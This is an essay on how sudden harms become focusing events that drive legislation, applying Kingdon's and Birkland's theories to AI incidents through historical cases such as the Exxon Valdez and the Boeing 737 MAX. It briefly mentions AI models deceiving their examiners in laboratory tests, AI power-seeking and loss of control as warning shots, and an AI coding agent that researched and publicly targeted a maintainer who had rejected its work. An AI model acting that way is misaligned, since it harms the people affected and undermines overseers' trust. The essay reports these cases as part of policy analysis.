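# Which AI Harm Will Be the First to Drive Regulation

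## What a focusing event is and how it can lead to a law

In the study of public policy, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that puts a problem on the political agenda and can lead to a law. Most textbook cases are disasters, such as plane crashes, hurricanes and terrorist attacks. Another is the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, after which the US Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Many people who work on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) expect an AI incident to have the same effect eventually. Several governments leaned towards deregulation in 2025, and in *AI risks are here*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Bracy asks which "shock event" governments will be unable to ignore.

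Many kinds of events could lead to AI regulation, including a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, a faked video, a crash, a cyberattack, a system that its makers cannot stop, and a wave of layoffs. It is hard to predict which of them would change the law, because many harmful events, even terrible ones, change no law. Political scientists have studied which events lead to new laws for four decades, and most of their vocabulary applies to AI.

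### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, introduced the term "focusing event" in the book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon had interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy to learn why some issues rise to the top of the government's agenda and others never do. One reason is that attention is scarce. Decision-makers who take up one issue have to ignore 99 others, as Cairney puts it in *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011), so small circles of officials and interest groups settle most questions out of public view.

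The rest of Kingdon's answer describes three "streams" that run through the political system, each mostly at its own pace. The problem stream holds the conditions that people think the government should do something about. Officials learn of them from indicators such as the unemployment rate, from feedback on existing programmes, and from focusing events. The policy stream holds the proposals, which specialists draft, criticise and revise, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable and in line with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what organised interests want, and what elected officials think the national mood is.

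A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. A law is likely only during such a period. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as saying that people who miss a window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along."

Somebody has to have a proposal ready and tie it to a problem when a window opens. Kingdon calls that person or group a policy entrepreneur. Entrepreneurs can be legislators, civil servants, campaigners or private citizens. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) describes their work as finding an unmet need and a solution for it, bearing the personal or political risk of promoting that solution, and building a team around it. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) attributes their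 success to framing the problem, having the solution ready and using the window. The solution usually exists before anyone is paying attention to the problem. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on AI crises by gabsherm, argues that the groups with most influence over the legislative response are those that refined their proposals and got to know the relevant officials before the crisis.

Put together, the route from event to statute looks roughly like this.

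1. Something harmful happens, and the press, the public and officials learn of it within hours or days.
2. Interested groups fight over its meaning. Those who want change present it as a failure of policy, and argue that the harm would have been smaller, or would not have happened, had their proposal been law.
3. The issue leaves the specialists who normally handle it and lands on the desks of senior politicians, who can deal with only a few things at a time.
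4. Entrepreneurs attach a proposal to the problem, and politicians commit themselves to acting. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a Brookings Institution report, calls this stage the "agenda window".
5. A separate "decision window" follows, in which the bill needs a majority and has to get past anyone with a veto. Party numbers and bargaining count for more here than public alarm does.

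An event can stall at any of these steps. School shootings in the United States almost always reach the third step but seldom get much further. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, music, lax parenting and underfunded youth programmes. Congress enacted harsher criminal penalties and funded school security, which were among the few things it had both the power and the votes to do. Opponents of change often need only wait, because the alarm fades and the drawbacks of acting become clearer as the weeks pass.

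### Birkland's narrower definition

Kingdon used "focusing event" for three different things: a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland has spent much of a career narrowing the term. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) argues that only a crisis or disaster is an event in the sense of happening at a definite time and place. One of Kingdon's examples of a symbol, the CAT scanner, came to stand for the rising cost of medicine, but no one can say exactly when. Activists also make and spread symbols all the time, while disasters such as earthquakes are unplanned. Birkland's objection is partly about method, because a researcher can count oil spills, measure their size and compare what followed, but can't do the same with symbols.

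Birkland's own definition dates from the 1997 book *After Disaster*, and it has five conditions.

- The event is sudden. Alarm comes from discovering a problem all at once, and a slow build-up gives everyone time to get used to it.
- It is relatively rare. Birkland suspects that frequent events stop working as focusing events, even when each is as bad as the last.
- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm in future. An event without a single victim can therefore qualify.
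- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest". For AI the second option matters more, since the users of one product may live anywhere.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Officials and industry then have no head start in which to deal with the matter quietly.

An event that meets the conditions is only a *potential* focusing event. It becomes an actual one if the agenda then moves. Birkland acknowledges that the theory is "retrodictive": one finds out how focal an event was by watching what happened afterwards, over about two years in Birkland's own studies. The five conditions can therefore identify in advance which AI incidents are candidates, but not which of them will become actual focusing events. The chance that an incident of a given kind goes on to change the law (its "conversion probability") has to be estimated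 from other evidence. Birkland does think that someone who knows both the event and the policy community around it can venture a prediction.

Birkland's paper adds two complications to the simple picture of one shock leading to one law. First, Kingdon held that focusing events need "accompaniments", such as another event of the same sort. All of his transport interviewees who brought up aviation accidents did so in 1979, after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago that year and two aircraft had collided over San Diego the year before. A second accident can make the first look like part of a trend rather than a fluke. Second, Birkland used to think that an event clarifies a problem and so narrows the choice of remedies, but now thinks that it does the reverse at first. The attacks of 11 September 2001 depended on weapons getting past airport screening and on cockpit doors that did not lock, yet the debate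 afterwards covered everything from bomb detection to the vetting of airport staff, most of it already familiar to aviation specialists. The range of remedies shrank only later, as politics ruled some out. An AI incident would probably widen the debate in the same way, with every group finding its own cause in it.

### Long crises, and the case of job loss

Birkland's conditions fit an earthquake well but a pandemic badly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, compares COVID-19 with them. The pandemic was rare and plainly harmful, but it was not sudden, at least for American policymakers, who had weeks of notice from China. Because it was global, the harm had no definable location. Officials also knew about it before the public did. The US public health agency activated its incident management structure on 7 January 2020, while widespread press coverage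 began only in February and March.

Yet COVID-19 dominated the agenda as completely as any hurricane. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, and COVID-19 cases had a far larger effect on both than SARS, Ebola or influenza. Congress enacted eleven related laws between March and August 2020. Nearly all of them paid for relief or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none was designed to prevent the next pandemic.

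The paper proposes placing crises on two scales, how fast the signs of harm accumulate and how long the effects last, instead of treating indicators and focusing events as opposites.

| Signs of harm | Duration | Example | Usual political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | Short | SARS, 2003 | The classic focusing event: a spike of attention, then modest fixes |
| Rapid | Long | COVID-19 | Several policy windows, used mainly for relief |
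| Gradual | Long | Avian influenza | Preparations, made with time to spare |
| Gradual | Short | Most Ebola outbreaks before 2014 | Little attention in Washington |

Not all scholars have accepted the stricter usage. A later article, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, calls the pandemic a prime example of a massive global focusing event. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it matters for AI because some of the most widely feared AI harms are slow.

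Job loss does not meet Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. Employers shed staff one firm at a time over months or years, so it does not happen on any single day. It is not rare either, since people lose jobs for many reasons, and the share due to AI is open to argument. The harm may well fall on a community of interest, such as translators or call-centre workers, but those workers know about it long before any minister does. If a single employer dismissed thousands of people in one morning and named AI as the reason, that would come much closer to meeting the conditions, but the focusing event would be the announcement rather than job loss in general.

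The revised scheme classes job loss as a long crisis with gradual signs. Indicators drive the politics of such a crisis, and the unemployment rate is among the most closely watched. If unemployment jumped within weeks, the scheme would group job loss with COVID-19, and that precedent suggests lawmakers would respond with relief, such as income support or retraining money, more than with limits on AI itself. There is also some evidence that politicians respond to public concern about the economy in particular. Signé reports a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the agenda of Congress when people discussed economics, but not when they discussed ethics.

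### Warning shots, near misses and scandals

People who worry about very capable AI tend to talk about warning shots rather than focusing events. A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the term for early, containable failures that give tangible evidence of AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended. Some writers reserve the term for incidents in which nobody gets hurt, while others mean something on the scale of a major terrorist attack. The forum post *Warning shots for AI existential risk* defines warning shots by their effect, as events that could settle the question for people still waiting for evidence about superintelligence.

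A warning shot provides evidence of a danger, whereas a focusing event has political effects, so an event can easily be one without being the other. For example, a laboratory test in which a model deceives its examiners may alarm every researcher who reads about it, but voters may never hear of it. A fatal driverless car crash may lead to a law within the year even if it reveals nothing about superintelligence.

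There are also reasons to doubt that a warning shot would be enough. Carlsmith notes that attention may not produce a solution if the technical problem is hard, and that more capable systems may give fewer warnings even if nobody has fixed the underlying fault. Holly Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025) criticizes the hope from a campaigner's perspective: "Regulation cannot be written in blood alone." This is close to Kingdon's view of entrepreneurs, though Elmore puts it more angrily. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using game theory. It models a race in which each AI developer compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. The harm from a disaster reduces both payoffs equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A small disaster would frighten everyone without reducing the pressure to deploy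 first, and could even increase that pressure if each developer rated its own odds above its rival's. The exception is a shock severe enough for regulators to impose liability from outside. The result depends on a winner-takes-all race, which is a strong assumption. If it holds, a warning shot slows the race mainly through the rules that follow it.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It can meet Birkland's conditions, since possible harm counts, but it is at a disadvantage because no one has died and the people responsible can point to the safeguards that worked, as the nuclear industry did after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Record-keepers disagree about how to treat such cases. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes harm that AI "very nearly caused",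 while recent regulation tends to define narrower categories tied to harm. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs its own AI incident monitor. Its methods page, *Event Registry data*, uses "incident or hazard" for an event that might or might not lead to harm, and "accident" only for one that does.

Scandals are about conduct, where somebody did wrong or kept quiet about a known danger. The academic glossary entry *Focussing Events*, by Hudson, lists scandals alongside disasters and also includes widely discussed books and films, which fits Kingdon's broad notion. Birkland's conditions would exclude most scandals, because insiders knew before the public did and the conduct often stretches over years. In practice, a disaster can also be a scandal. An accident becomes far more useful to a policy entrepreneur once leaked emails show that the company foresaw it.

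### What "first" and "drive" mean

There are now so many AI incidents that almost any AI law follows one. Saying that an event *drove* a law should mean more than that it came first, and three tests help to judge whether it did.

If an event led to a law, the law's sponsors or text should cite it. Floor speeches, preambles, hearing witnesses and bills named after a victim all count. This is weak evidence on its own, because a competent policy entrepreneur will also cite a recent tragedy to promote a bill that was already written.

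The bill, or the decisive change in its prospects, should come after the event and while attention lasts. Birkland's two years is a sensible outer limit for most cases. Official dates can mislead. The official introduction date of the $2 trillion CARES Act, the main American relief law for COVID-19, is January 2019, almost a year before anyone had identified the disease, because Congress put the relief package into an older, unrelated bill.

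Third, no similar rule should have been about to pass anyway. This test is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the event. Three Mile Island is a standard caution. The shift from promoting American nuclear power to regulating it was well under way by 1974, five years before the accident that many people credit with the industry's collapse. The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after 11 September 2001, is a harder case. The political right had wanted many of its provisions for years without making progress, so the attacks drove the law's passage even though they did not supply its contents. Birkland concludes that events break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create new policies by themselves. An event that breaks a deadlock passes the third test, while one that only speeds up a trend passes it partly.

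Which harm is the first to drive regulation depends on where one looks and on what counts as regulation. American states considered more than 150 pieces of AI legislation between 2019 and 2022, according to *How new issues become polarized* (2026), nearly all of them before most people had used a chatbot. If bills count, AI regulation began years ago, and much of it did not respond to a particular disaster. If only statutes count, the answer still differs for a state, a country and the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 was proposed in 2021. Executive orders may also count. Hogan Lovells' *The narrowing window for AI policy* discusses an American order of 2026 that introduced voluntary pre-release review for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Such an order can be issued much faster than a statute, but a later president can revoke it, and nobody is required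 to take part in a voluntary scheme.

Policy windows can also open without a harm to trigger them. Tech Policy Press' *The end of the beginning for AI policy* argues that one opened in 2022, before most of the truly harmful large-scale capabilities had appeared, and that legislators were tempted to write rules for technology that did not yet exist. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised people who wanted AI legislation to prepare for the period just after the 2026 midterm elections, a window whose timing was known in advance.

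Which AI harm will be the first to drive regulation depends on what counts as regulation. Under a strict definition, it will be the first kind of incident to pass all three tests for a binding national statute. If a state law or an executive order counts, the answer may be different, and the incident may already have happened.

### Six kinds of AI incident

Incidents can be sorted into six kinds by who gets hurt, whether anyone meant the harm, and whether it happens at a particular moment. These features matter most for the politics.

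- Harm to an identifiable user: an AI product injures a person who was using it and whom the public comes to know by name or story, such as a teenager who dies after confiding in a chatbot.
- Abuse with synthetic media: someone uses AI to fake the image, voice or video of a real person, for sexual humiliation, fraud or political deceit.
- Accident with a deployed system: a system in ordinary service fails and hurts people or property, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian.
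- Deliberate misuse for attack: a criminal, terrorist or hostile state uses AI to help carry out a cyberattack, build a weapon or do similar damage.
- Loss of control: an AI system acts outside what its developer or user intended, and they fail to stop it in time.
- Slow diffuse harm: damage spreads thinly over many people with no single moment of onset, as with job loss.

Some harms fit more than one category. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested its proposed rules for raising an international alarm on ten real cases. One was psychological harm to chatbot users, for which the paper cites OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 people a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT. The paper describes this case as having "no discrete trigger event", which makes it a slow diffuse harm, but a single death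 among those users would be a harm to an identifiable user. In another case, an AI coding agent researched a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its work and publicly targeted them. This was a small loss of control with one identifiable victim, who was not a user of the system, and under the paper's rules it merited an alert but no escalation.

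## Incidents in other technologies: when laws followed and when they did not

Nobody can yet measure the conversion probability of an AI incident, but the record of incidents in older technologies shows how Congress responded to them. It passed statutes after steamboat boiler explosions, a poisonous medicine that killed more than a hundred people, the grounding of the *Exxon Valdez* and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. It passed little or nothing after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the Therac-25 radiation overdoses and the theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax. Useful facts for comparing these cases include how many people were harmed, how long any law took, whether a bill already existed and who fought it.

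### Steamboat boilers, 1816 to 1852

Steamboats spread along American rivers from the 1810s, and their boilers kept blowing up. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a history by a Harvard law student, puts the deaths between 1816 and 1852 in the thousands. According to the paper, Congress took so long to act because steamboat owners objected to regulation, experts disagreed about what made boilers explode, and many members doubted that the Constitution allowed Congress to interfere with private property. The federal government had never regulated a private industry to protect the public.

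State and local governments were the first to try regulating the boats. Philadelphia appointed a panel that recommended rules, but the state legislature ignored them. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, and five more states followed over the next decade. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws achieved almost nothing because each covered only travel within one state, and the boats crossed state lines.

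The U.S. Congress passed a steamboat safety law on 7 July 1838, about 22 years after the first deaths from steamboat explosions. It was already considering a bill that spring when the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and killed well over a hundred people. The Act required inspections of hulls and boilers by "skilled and competent" people with no stake in making steam engines. It also exposed captains to manslaughter charges. In 1853, a federal court in New York held in *United States v. Farnham* that prosecutors did not have to prove wilful misconduct.

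The explosions continued, and Congress took another 14 years to pass a much stronger law. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, counts seven boiler explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before that law. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the Act reformed the engineering profession on the western rivers, introduced new safety devices and created a federal inspection service.

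*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study of explosions, deaths and traffic, finds that steamboat boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, even before Congress acted. The 1852 law, unlike the 1838 law, cut explosions sharply at first, but government research on boilers may have done more for safety than either. Congress was therefore responding to the disasters people heard about rather than to the underlying risk. The case also gives some support to Birkland's suspicion that events have less political effect when they are frequent. Americans lived with exploding boilers for a generation, and the two laws came when several bad accidents happened close together.

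### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

The law followed much faster in the drug case. Sulfanilamide was a successful new treatment for streptococcal infections, sold as tablets and powder. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version, and its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. According to Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the company tested the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not the toxicity, which the law did not require it to test. It sent out 633 shipments in September. The drug killed 105 people, according to Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children among them.

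The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to seize a medicine for being deadly. It could recover Massengill's elixir only because the product was misbranded, since the word "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to recover it. The FDA's head, Walter Campbell, said this publicly and called for a new statute.

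Senator Royal Copeland had introduced a bill in June 1933, years before the first reports of deaths. President Roosevelt signed a later version on 25 June 1938, about eight and a half months after those reports. David Cavers, a law professor who helped to draft the original bill, describes the opposition in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Makers of patent medicines wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once, publishers feared for their advertising revenue, the Federal Trade Commission did not want to share its control over advertising, and fruit growers worried about limits on pesticide residues. Roosevelt supported the bill but never made it a priority.

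*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) treats the deaths and the Act as a case of what scholars of regulation call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event shows what an unregulated market can do, the public is outraged, and elected officials respond. A competing account, capture theory, holds that industries tend to get the rules they want.

Cavers's evidence fits the tragedy narrative only in part. Newspapers and radio stations carried warnings about the elixir for weeks, but the bill got little coverage. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put it on the front page once in five years, and then only because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill. If the public barely knew the bill existed, the pressure on Congress must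 have come largely through people who did know, such as Campbell and the national women's organisations that had lobbied for years.

Cavers also writes that there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". Industry expected one, and feared losing consumers' goodwill if it killed the bill. The fight was over how much the bill would contain. The third test of whether an event drove a law is whether a similar rule was about to pass anyway. For most of the Act, the answer is probably yes, sooner or later.

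The exception is the section on new drugs, which Congress added after the deaths and which required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The drafters of 1933 had left the FDA as a policing agency that acted after the event, and Cavers thought a licensing system would have been politically impossible. The elixir deaths made a mild form of licensing possible. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), the FDA had only 60 days to block an unsafe drug and could not require proof that a drug worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962, after thalidomide.

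### The *Exxon Valdez*, 1989

The *Exxon Valdez* spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989. The grounding killed no one, but Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months, with no dissenting votes in either chamber on the final text.

A bill on oil spill liability and compensation had been around for 14 years. In *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*, Jones (1989), the congressman who chaired the responsible House committee, gives an unusually frank account of its troubles. He writes that nearly everyone agreed that spillers should pay and that a fund financed by the industry should compensate victims quickly. The House passed some version of the bill in five Congresses. The main obstacle was preemption, the question of whether the federal law would override the states' own liability laws and clean-up funds. The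 House usually wanted it to, but the Senate refused.

Disasters came and went in the meantime.

- In December 1976 the *Argo Merchant* grounded off Nantucket and lost about 8.5 million gallons. The House passed a bill by 322 votes to 59 the next September. The Senate passed a different one in October 1978, ten days before the session ended, and there was no time to reconcile them.
- In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz* lost 68 million gallons off Brittany.
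- In June 1979 the Ixtoc I well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico and leaked for nine months, in what was then the largest spill in history. The House passed its bill the following year by 288 votes to 11.

Then another disaster, the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, turned Congress's attention to hazardous chemicals. Jones and colleagues attached their oil provisions to the chemical clean-up bill, which looked certain to pass, but negotiators dropped them at the end. The chemical law became known as "Superfund", a nickname first used for the oil fund. Focusing events can compete with one another for attention, and a nearly finished bill may fail as a result.

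After 1981 the Reagan administration opposed the oil bill for three years before changing its mind. By 1986 Congress had approved a tax to pay for the fund but had not agreed on the law to create it. Jones introduced another version on 16 March 1989, eight days before the Alaska spill.

Debate over oil spill legislation continued after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and more spills followed. Three happened within about a day in June 1989, in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and the Houston Ship Channel, and several others happened in 1990. *30 Years Ago*, a history by the federal ocean agency NOAA, lists them alongside the progress of the Oil Pollution Act. They are a good example of the "accompaniments" that Kingdon thought a focusing event needed. The House passed the bill by 375 to 5 in November 1989, the Senate amended it, and the two chambers settled their differences in a long conference.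 President George H.W. Bush signed the bill on 18 August 1990.

The final Act differed from the bill the House had spent 14 years trying to pass. Mulkern (2010), in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, interviewed people who had worked on it, and they recalled preemption as one of the last points to be settled. The states kept their own laws. Bush got a cap on liability for damages after threatening a veto, and smaller ships got extra time to fit double hulls. Jones's versions were mostly about compensation, but the final Act added requirements to prevent spills and prepare for them (Congressional Research Service, 2010). The spill broke the deadlock by making it too hard for either side to hold out, and the side that had been trying hardest to pass a bill gave way on preemption, the main issue.

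In April 2010, the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing many times more oil than the *Exxon Valdez*. A Senate bill would have lifted the $75 million cap on damages, which dated from 1990 and was a small fraction of the spill's cost. Republicans and some Democrats from oil states opposed the bill, and Congress never passed it. A 2012 law on the spill mainly directed the penalty money to the Gulf states.

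This comparison is more useful than most because the industry, the legislature and the type of harm are the same. People who had worked on the 1990 Act gave Mulkern several reasons why it was harder to pass a law after the second spill, none of them related to the size of the spill. In 1989 there were more moderates in both parties, and Bush wanted environmental achievements to campaign on. The pictures from Alaska were also more striking, and oil was cheap, so voters had less reason to fear a loss of production.

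### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after its second crash, when two similar accidents in under five months no longer looked like bad luck or bad piloting. The grounding came within days. Congressional committees then investigated for more than a year and published embarrassing internal messages from Boeing employees. Relatives of the dead lobbied persistently, including the parents of Samya Stumo, a young American killed in the second crash, in Ethiopia. In December 2020, 21 months after that crash, Congress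 passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a huge spending bill.

Congress had no long-standing draft to take up, and policy had been moving in the opposite direction. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft, and Congress had expanded that arrangement in a law signed on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash. Manufacturers and the FAA defended the arrangement afterwards, and it survived. But the new Act gave the FAA a say over which employees could do this work, required companies to disclose information about safety-critical systems, and penalised managers who pressured certifying staff.

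Of the four cases that produced laws, this one passes the third test most clearly. Congress very likely would not have tightened certification in 2020 if neither aircraft had crashed. The case also shows that a bill does not have to be ready before the incident, although writing one afterward takes time and someone has to keep attention on the issue.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About 140,000 people left the area. The reactor released little radiation, and nobody died at the time.

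The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island drew enormous attention and led to many changes, mostly without new statutes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used its existing power to rewrite its safety rules. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes two of its reforms: at least two NRC inspectors working at every plant, and a new approach to safety based on calculating the probability of particular accidents. The paper dates the resident inspectors from the accident, but the NRC had started that programme about two years earlier and expanded it afterwards. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share lessons. Congress attached emergency-planning requirements to the NRC's 1980 authorisation, but it did not reorganise nuclear regulation as it later reorganised the law on oil spills.

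In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and gives two reasons why oil spills and nuclear accidents differed. First, anyone could see the damage the *Exxon Valdez* had done to the Alaskan coast, while the effects of Three Mile Island were intangible. Second, people had already taken sides on nuclear power. Opponents saw the accident as proof that reactors were unsafe, while supporters saw the containment building working as designed. No one supported oil spills, and although the oil industry wanted limits on its liability, it could support a law on spills without conceding that tankers should not exist.

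Polarisation can't be the whole explanation, because some of the change people wanted did happen. The NRC's reforms may have reduced the pressure on Congress, since members who wanted to be seen responding could point to them.

### Therac-25 and Equifax

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, killing at least three. AECL had removed the hardware interlocks that protected patients on earlier models and relied on software instead. The software had errors that appeared only when an operator typed in a particular sequence or at a particular moment.

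The Therac-25 is a discouraging precedent for AI. Software errors in this radiation therapy machine killed patients, and engineers still study the case, but most of the public never heard of it. Few machines existed, the accidents were spread across four hospitals and 19 months, and the victims already had cancer. The manufacturer, AECL, at first told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Hospitals had no legal duty to report such injuries to the FDA, so the agency learned of some of them late. The accidents therefore did not meet Birkland's condition that the public and officials learn of an event at virtually the same time. The FDA eventually declared the machine defective and made AECL correct it, using powers it already had. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report serious injuries from medical devices, but that was a general law with other causes, including heart valve failures.

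In September 2017 Equifax announced that hackers had stolen personal data, including Social Security numbers, on what turned out to be about 147 million Americans. They got in through a known flaw in web software that the company had failed to fix. Almost every member of Congress had constituents who were affected. The story led the news, the chief executive resigned, and lawmakers from both parties shouted at him in hearings. Members had already been introducing bills on data security and breach notification for over a decade.

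None of the data-security bills that followed the Equifax breach became law. One reason, as with oil spill legislation, was that companies wanted a federal law to override the states' laws, and many Democrats and state officials would not accept that. Congress did give consumers the right to freeze their credit files for free, in a May 2018 law whose main purpose was to loosen the rules for banks. Seven weeks after Equifax announced the breach, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to strike down a rule that would have made it easier for consumers to join class actions against financial companies. The Federal Trade Commission and the states later reached a settlement with Equifax worth at least $575 million.

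The Equifax theft harmed far more people than all the other cases combined, if having one's data stolen counts as harm. But few victims could connect any loss to Equifax, and none became well known. The United States later charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, which suggests that the data went to an intelligence service rather than ordinary fraudsters, so many victims may never have suffered a noticeable loss.

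### What separates the two groups

| Case | Harm | Time to statute | Bill already drafted? | Main resistance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Thousands dead, 1816–1852 | 22 years to the first Act, 36 to the second | Yes, in 1838 | Owners; doubts about federal power | Weak law, then a strong one |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | 105 dead | About 8½ months | Yes, for four years | Drug makers, publishers, a rival agency | Safety checks before sale |
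| *Exxon Valdez* | Badly polluted coast; no deaths in the grounding | Just under 17 months | Yes, for 14 years | Disputes over state law and liability caps | Comprehensive law |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 dead | 21 months from the second crash | No | Manufacturers defending self-certification | Tighter certification |
| Three Mile Island | No immediate deaths; mass evacuation | No major statute | No single leading bill | Industry and its supporters | New rules from the regulator and industry |
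| Therac-25 | Six overdoses, at least three deaths | None | No | The manufacturer denied the fault | Recall and repairs |
| Equifax | About 147 million people's data | Eight months, for a minor provision | Yes, several | Disputes over state law; a deregulating majority | Free credit freezes; a settlement |
| *Deepwater Horizon* | 11 dead; a larger spill than Alaska's | No reform of liability | Yes, within months | Oil-state members of both parties | New rules; penalty money for the Gulf |

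The number of people harmed does not explain which incidents led to laws. Nobody died in the *Exxon Valdez* grounding, which led to a major law, while the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine killed at least three people. Having a bill already drafted helps a law pass sooner, and the two quickest major laws both had one. But bills were also waiting before the Equifax breach, which led to no major law, and none was waiting before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which did lead to one.

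Laws followed more often when the harm was visible and the culprit was obvious. The elixir, the tanker and the two airliners each left damage that anyone could understand and a single company to blame. Three Mile Island and Equifax had a culprit but no damage that people could see, and the Therac-25's damage and culprit became clear only after a long investigation. *Deepwater Horizon* is the exception, since it had visible damage and a culprit but the liability rules did not change.

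Whether an existing agency could deal with the problem by itself may matter as much, though it gets less attention. The FDA could not ban a poison in 1937, and no agency could create an oil compensation fund, so both required a statute. The NRC in 1979 and the FDA in 1987 could act under existing laws, and Congress let them do so. Aviation usually works this way as well. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* gives the example of reinforced cockpit doors, which the FAA required after 11 September 2001. The 737 MAX was different because the FAA's own supervision of Boeing was part of the scandal, so Congress could not credibly leave the matter to the agency.

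If that is right, the same amount of harm from AI could have quite different legal results depending on whether an agency already supervises the product. Regulators can already recall a driverless car or a diagnostic program that kills someone. When no agency clearly supervises a product, lawmakers have fewer ways to avoid deciding whether to legislate. An agency with adequate powers therefore makes a new rule more likely and a new statute less likely.

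The political setting could still outweigh all of this. Oil spills were close to a consensus issue in 1989 but had become a partisan one by 2010. Eight cases that differ in at least as many ways cannot show which feature determined whether a law followed. All eight are also American, and a parliamentary government with a secure majority would have fewer points at which a bill could stall.

### The disasters that nobody remembers

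A more basic problem with reasoning from cases like these is that people are more likely to remember a disaster if a law followed. That is partly why the elixir and the *Exxon Valdez* are still well known, and disasters that changed nothing drop out of the textbooks.

An article in a legal journal, *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, describes a "pattern of environmental crisis and legislative response" and supports it with Love Canal, Bhopal and the *Exxon Valdez*. All three led to statutes, so they could hardly have contradicted the pattern. Statistical work can have a similar limitation. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* examines how members of Congress voted after five disasters. All five were followed by congressional votes on new risk regulation, so the study can show whether a disaster changed how members voted, but not how often disasters lead to a vote.

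The error can be large. Suppose that 100 serious accidents happen, that Congress legislates after 5 of them, and that historians remember all 5 but only 5 of the other 95. Someone working from the history books would estimate the probability that an accident leads to legislation at 50 per cent, when it is 5 per cent. Adding a few well-known incidents that did not lead to legislation, such as Three Mile Island and Equifax, does not solve this, because they are famous too. They can help explain why prominent events fail to produce legislation, but they provide no evidence about the far more numerous events that never became prominent.

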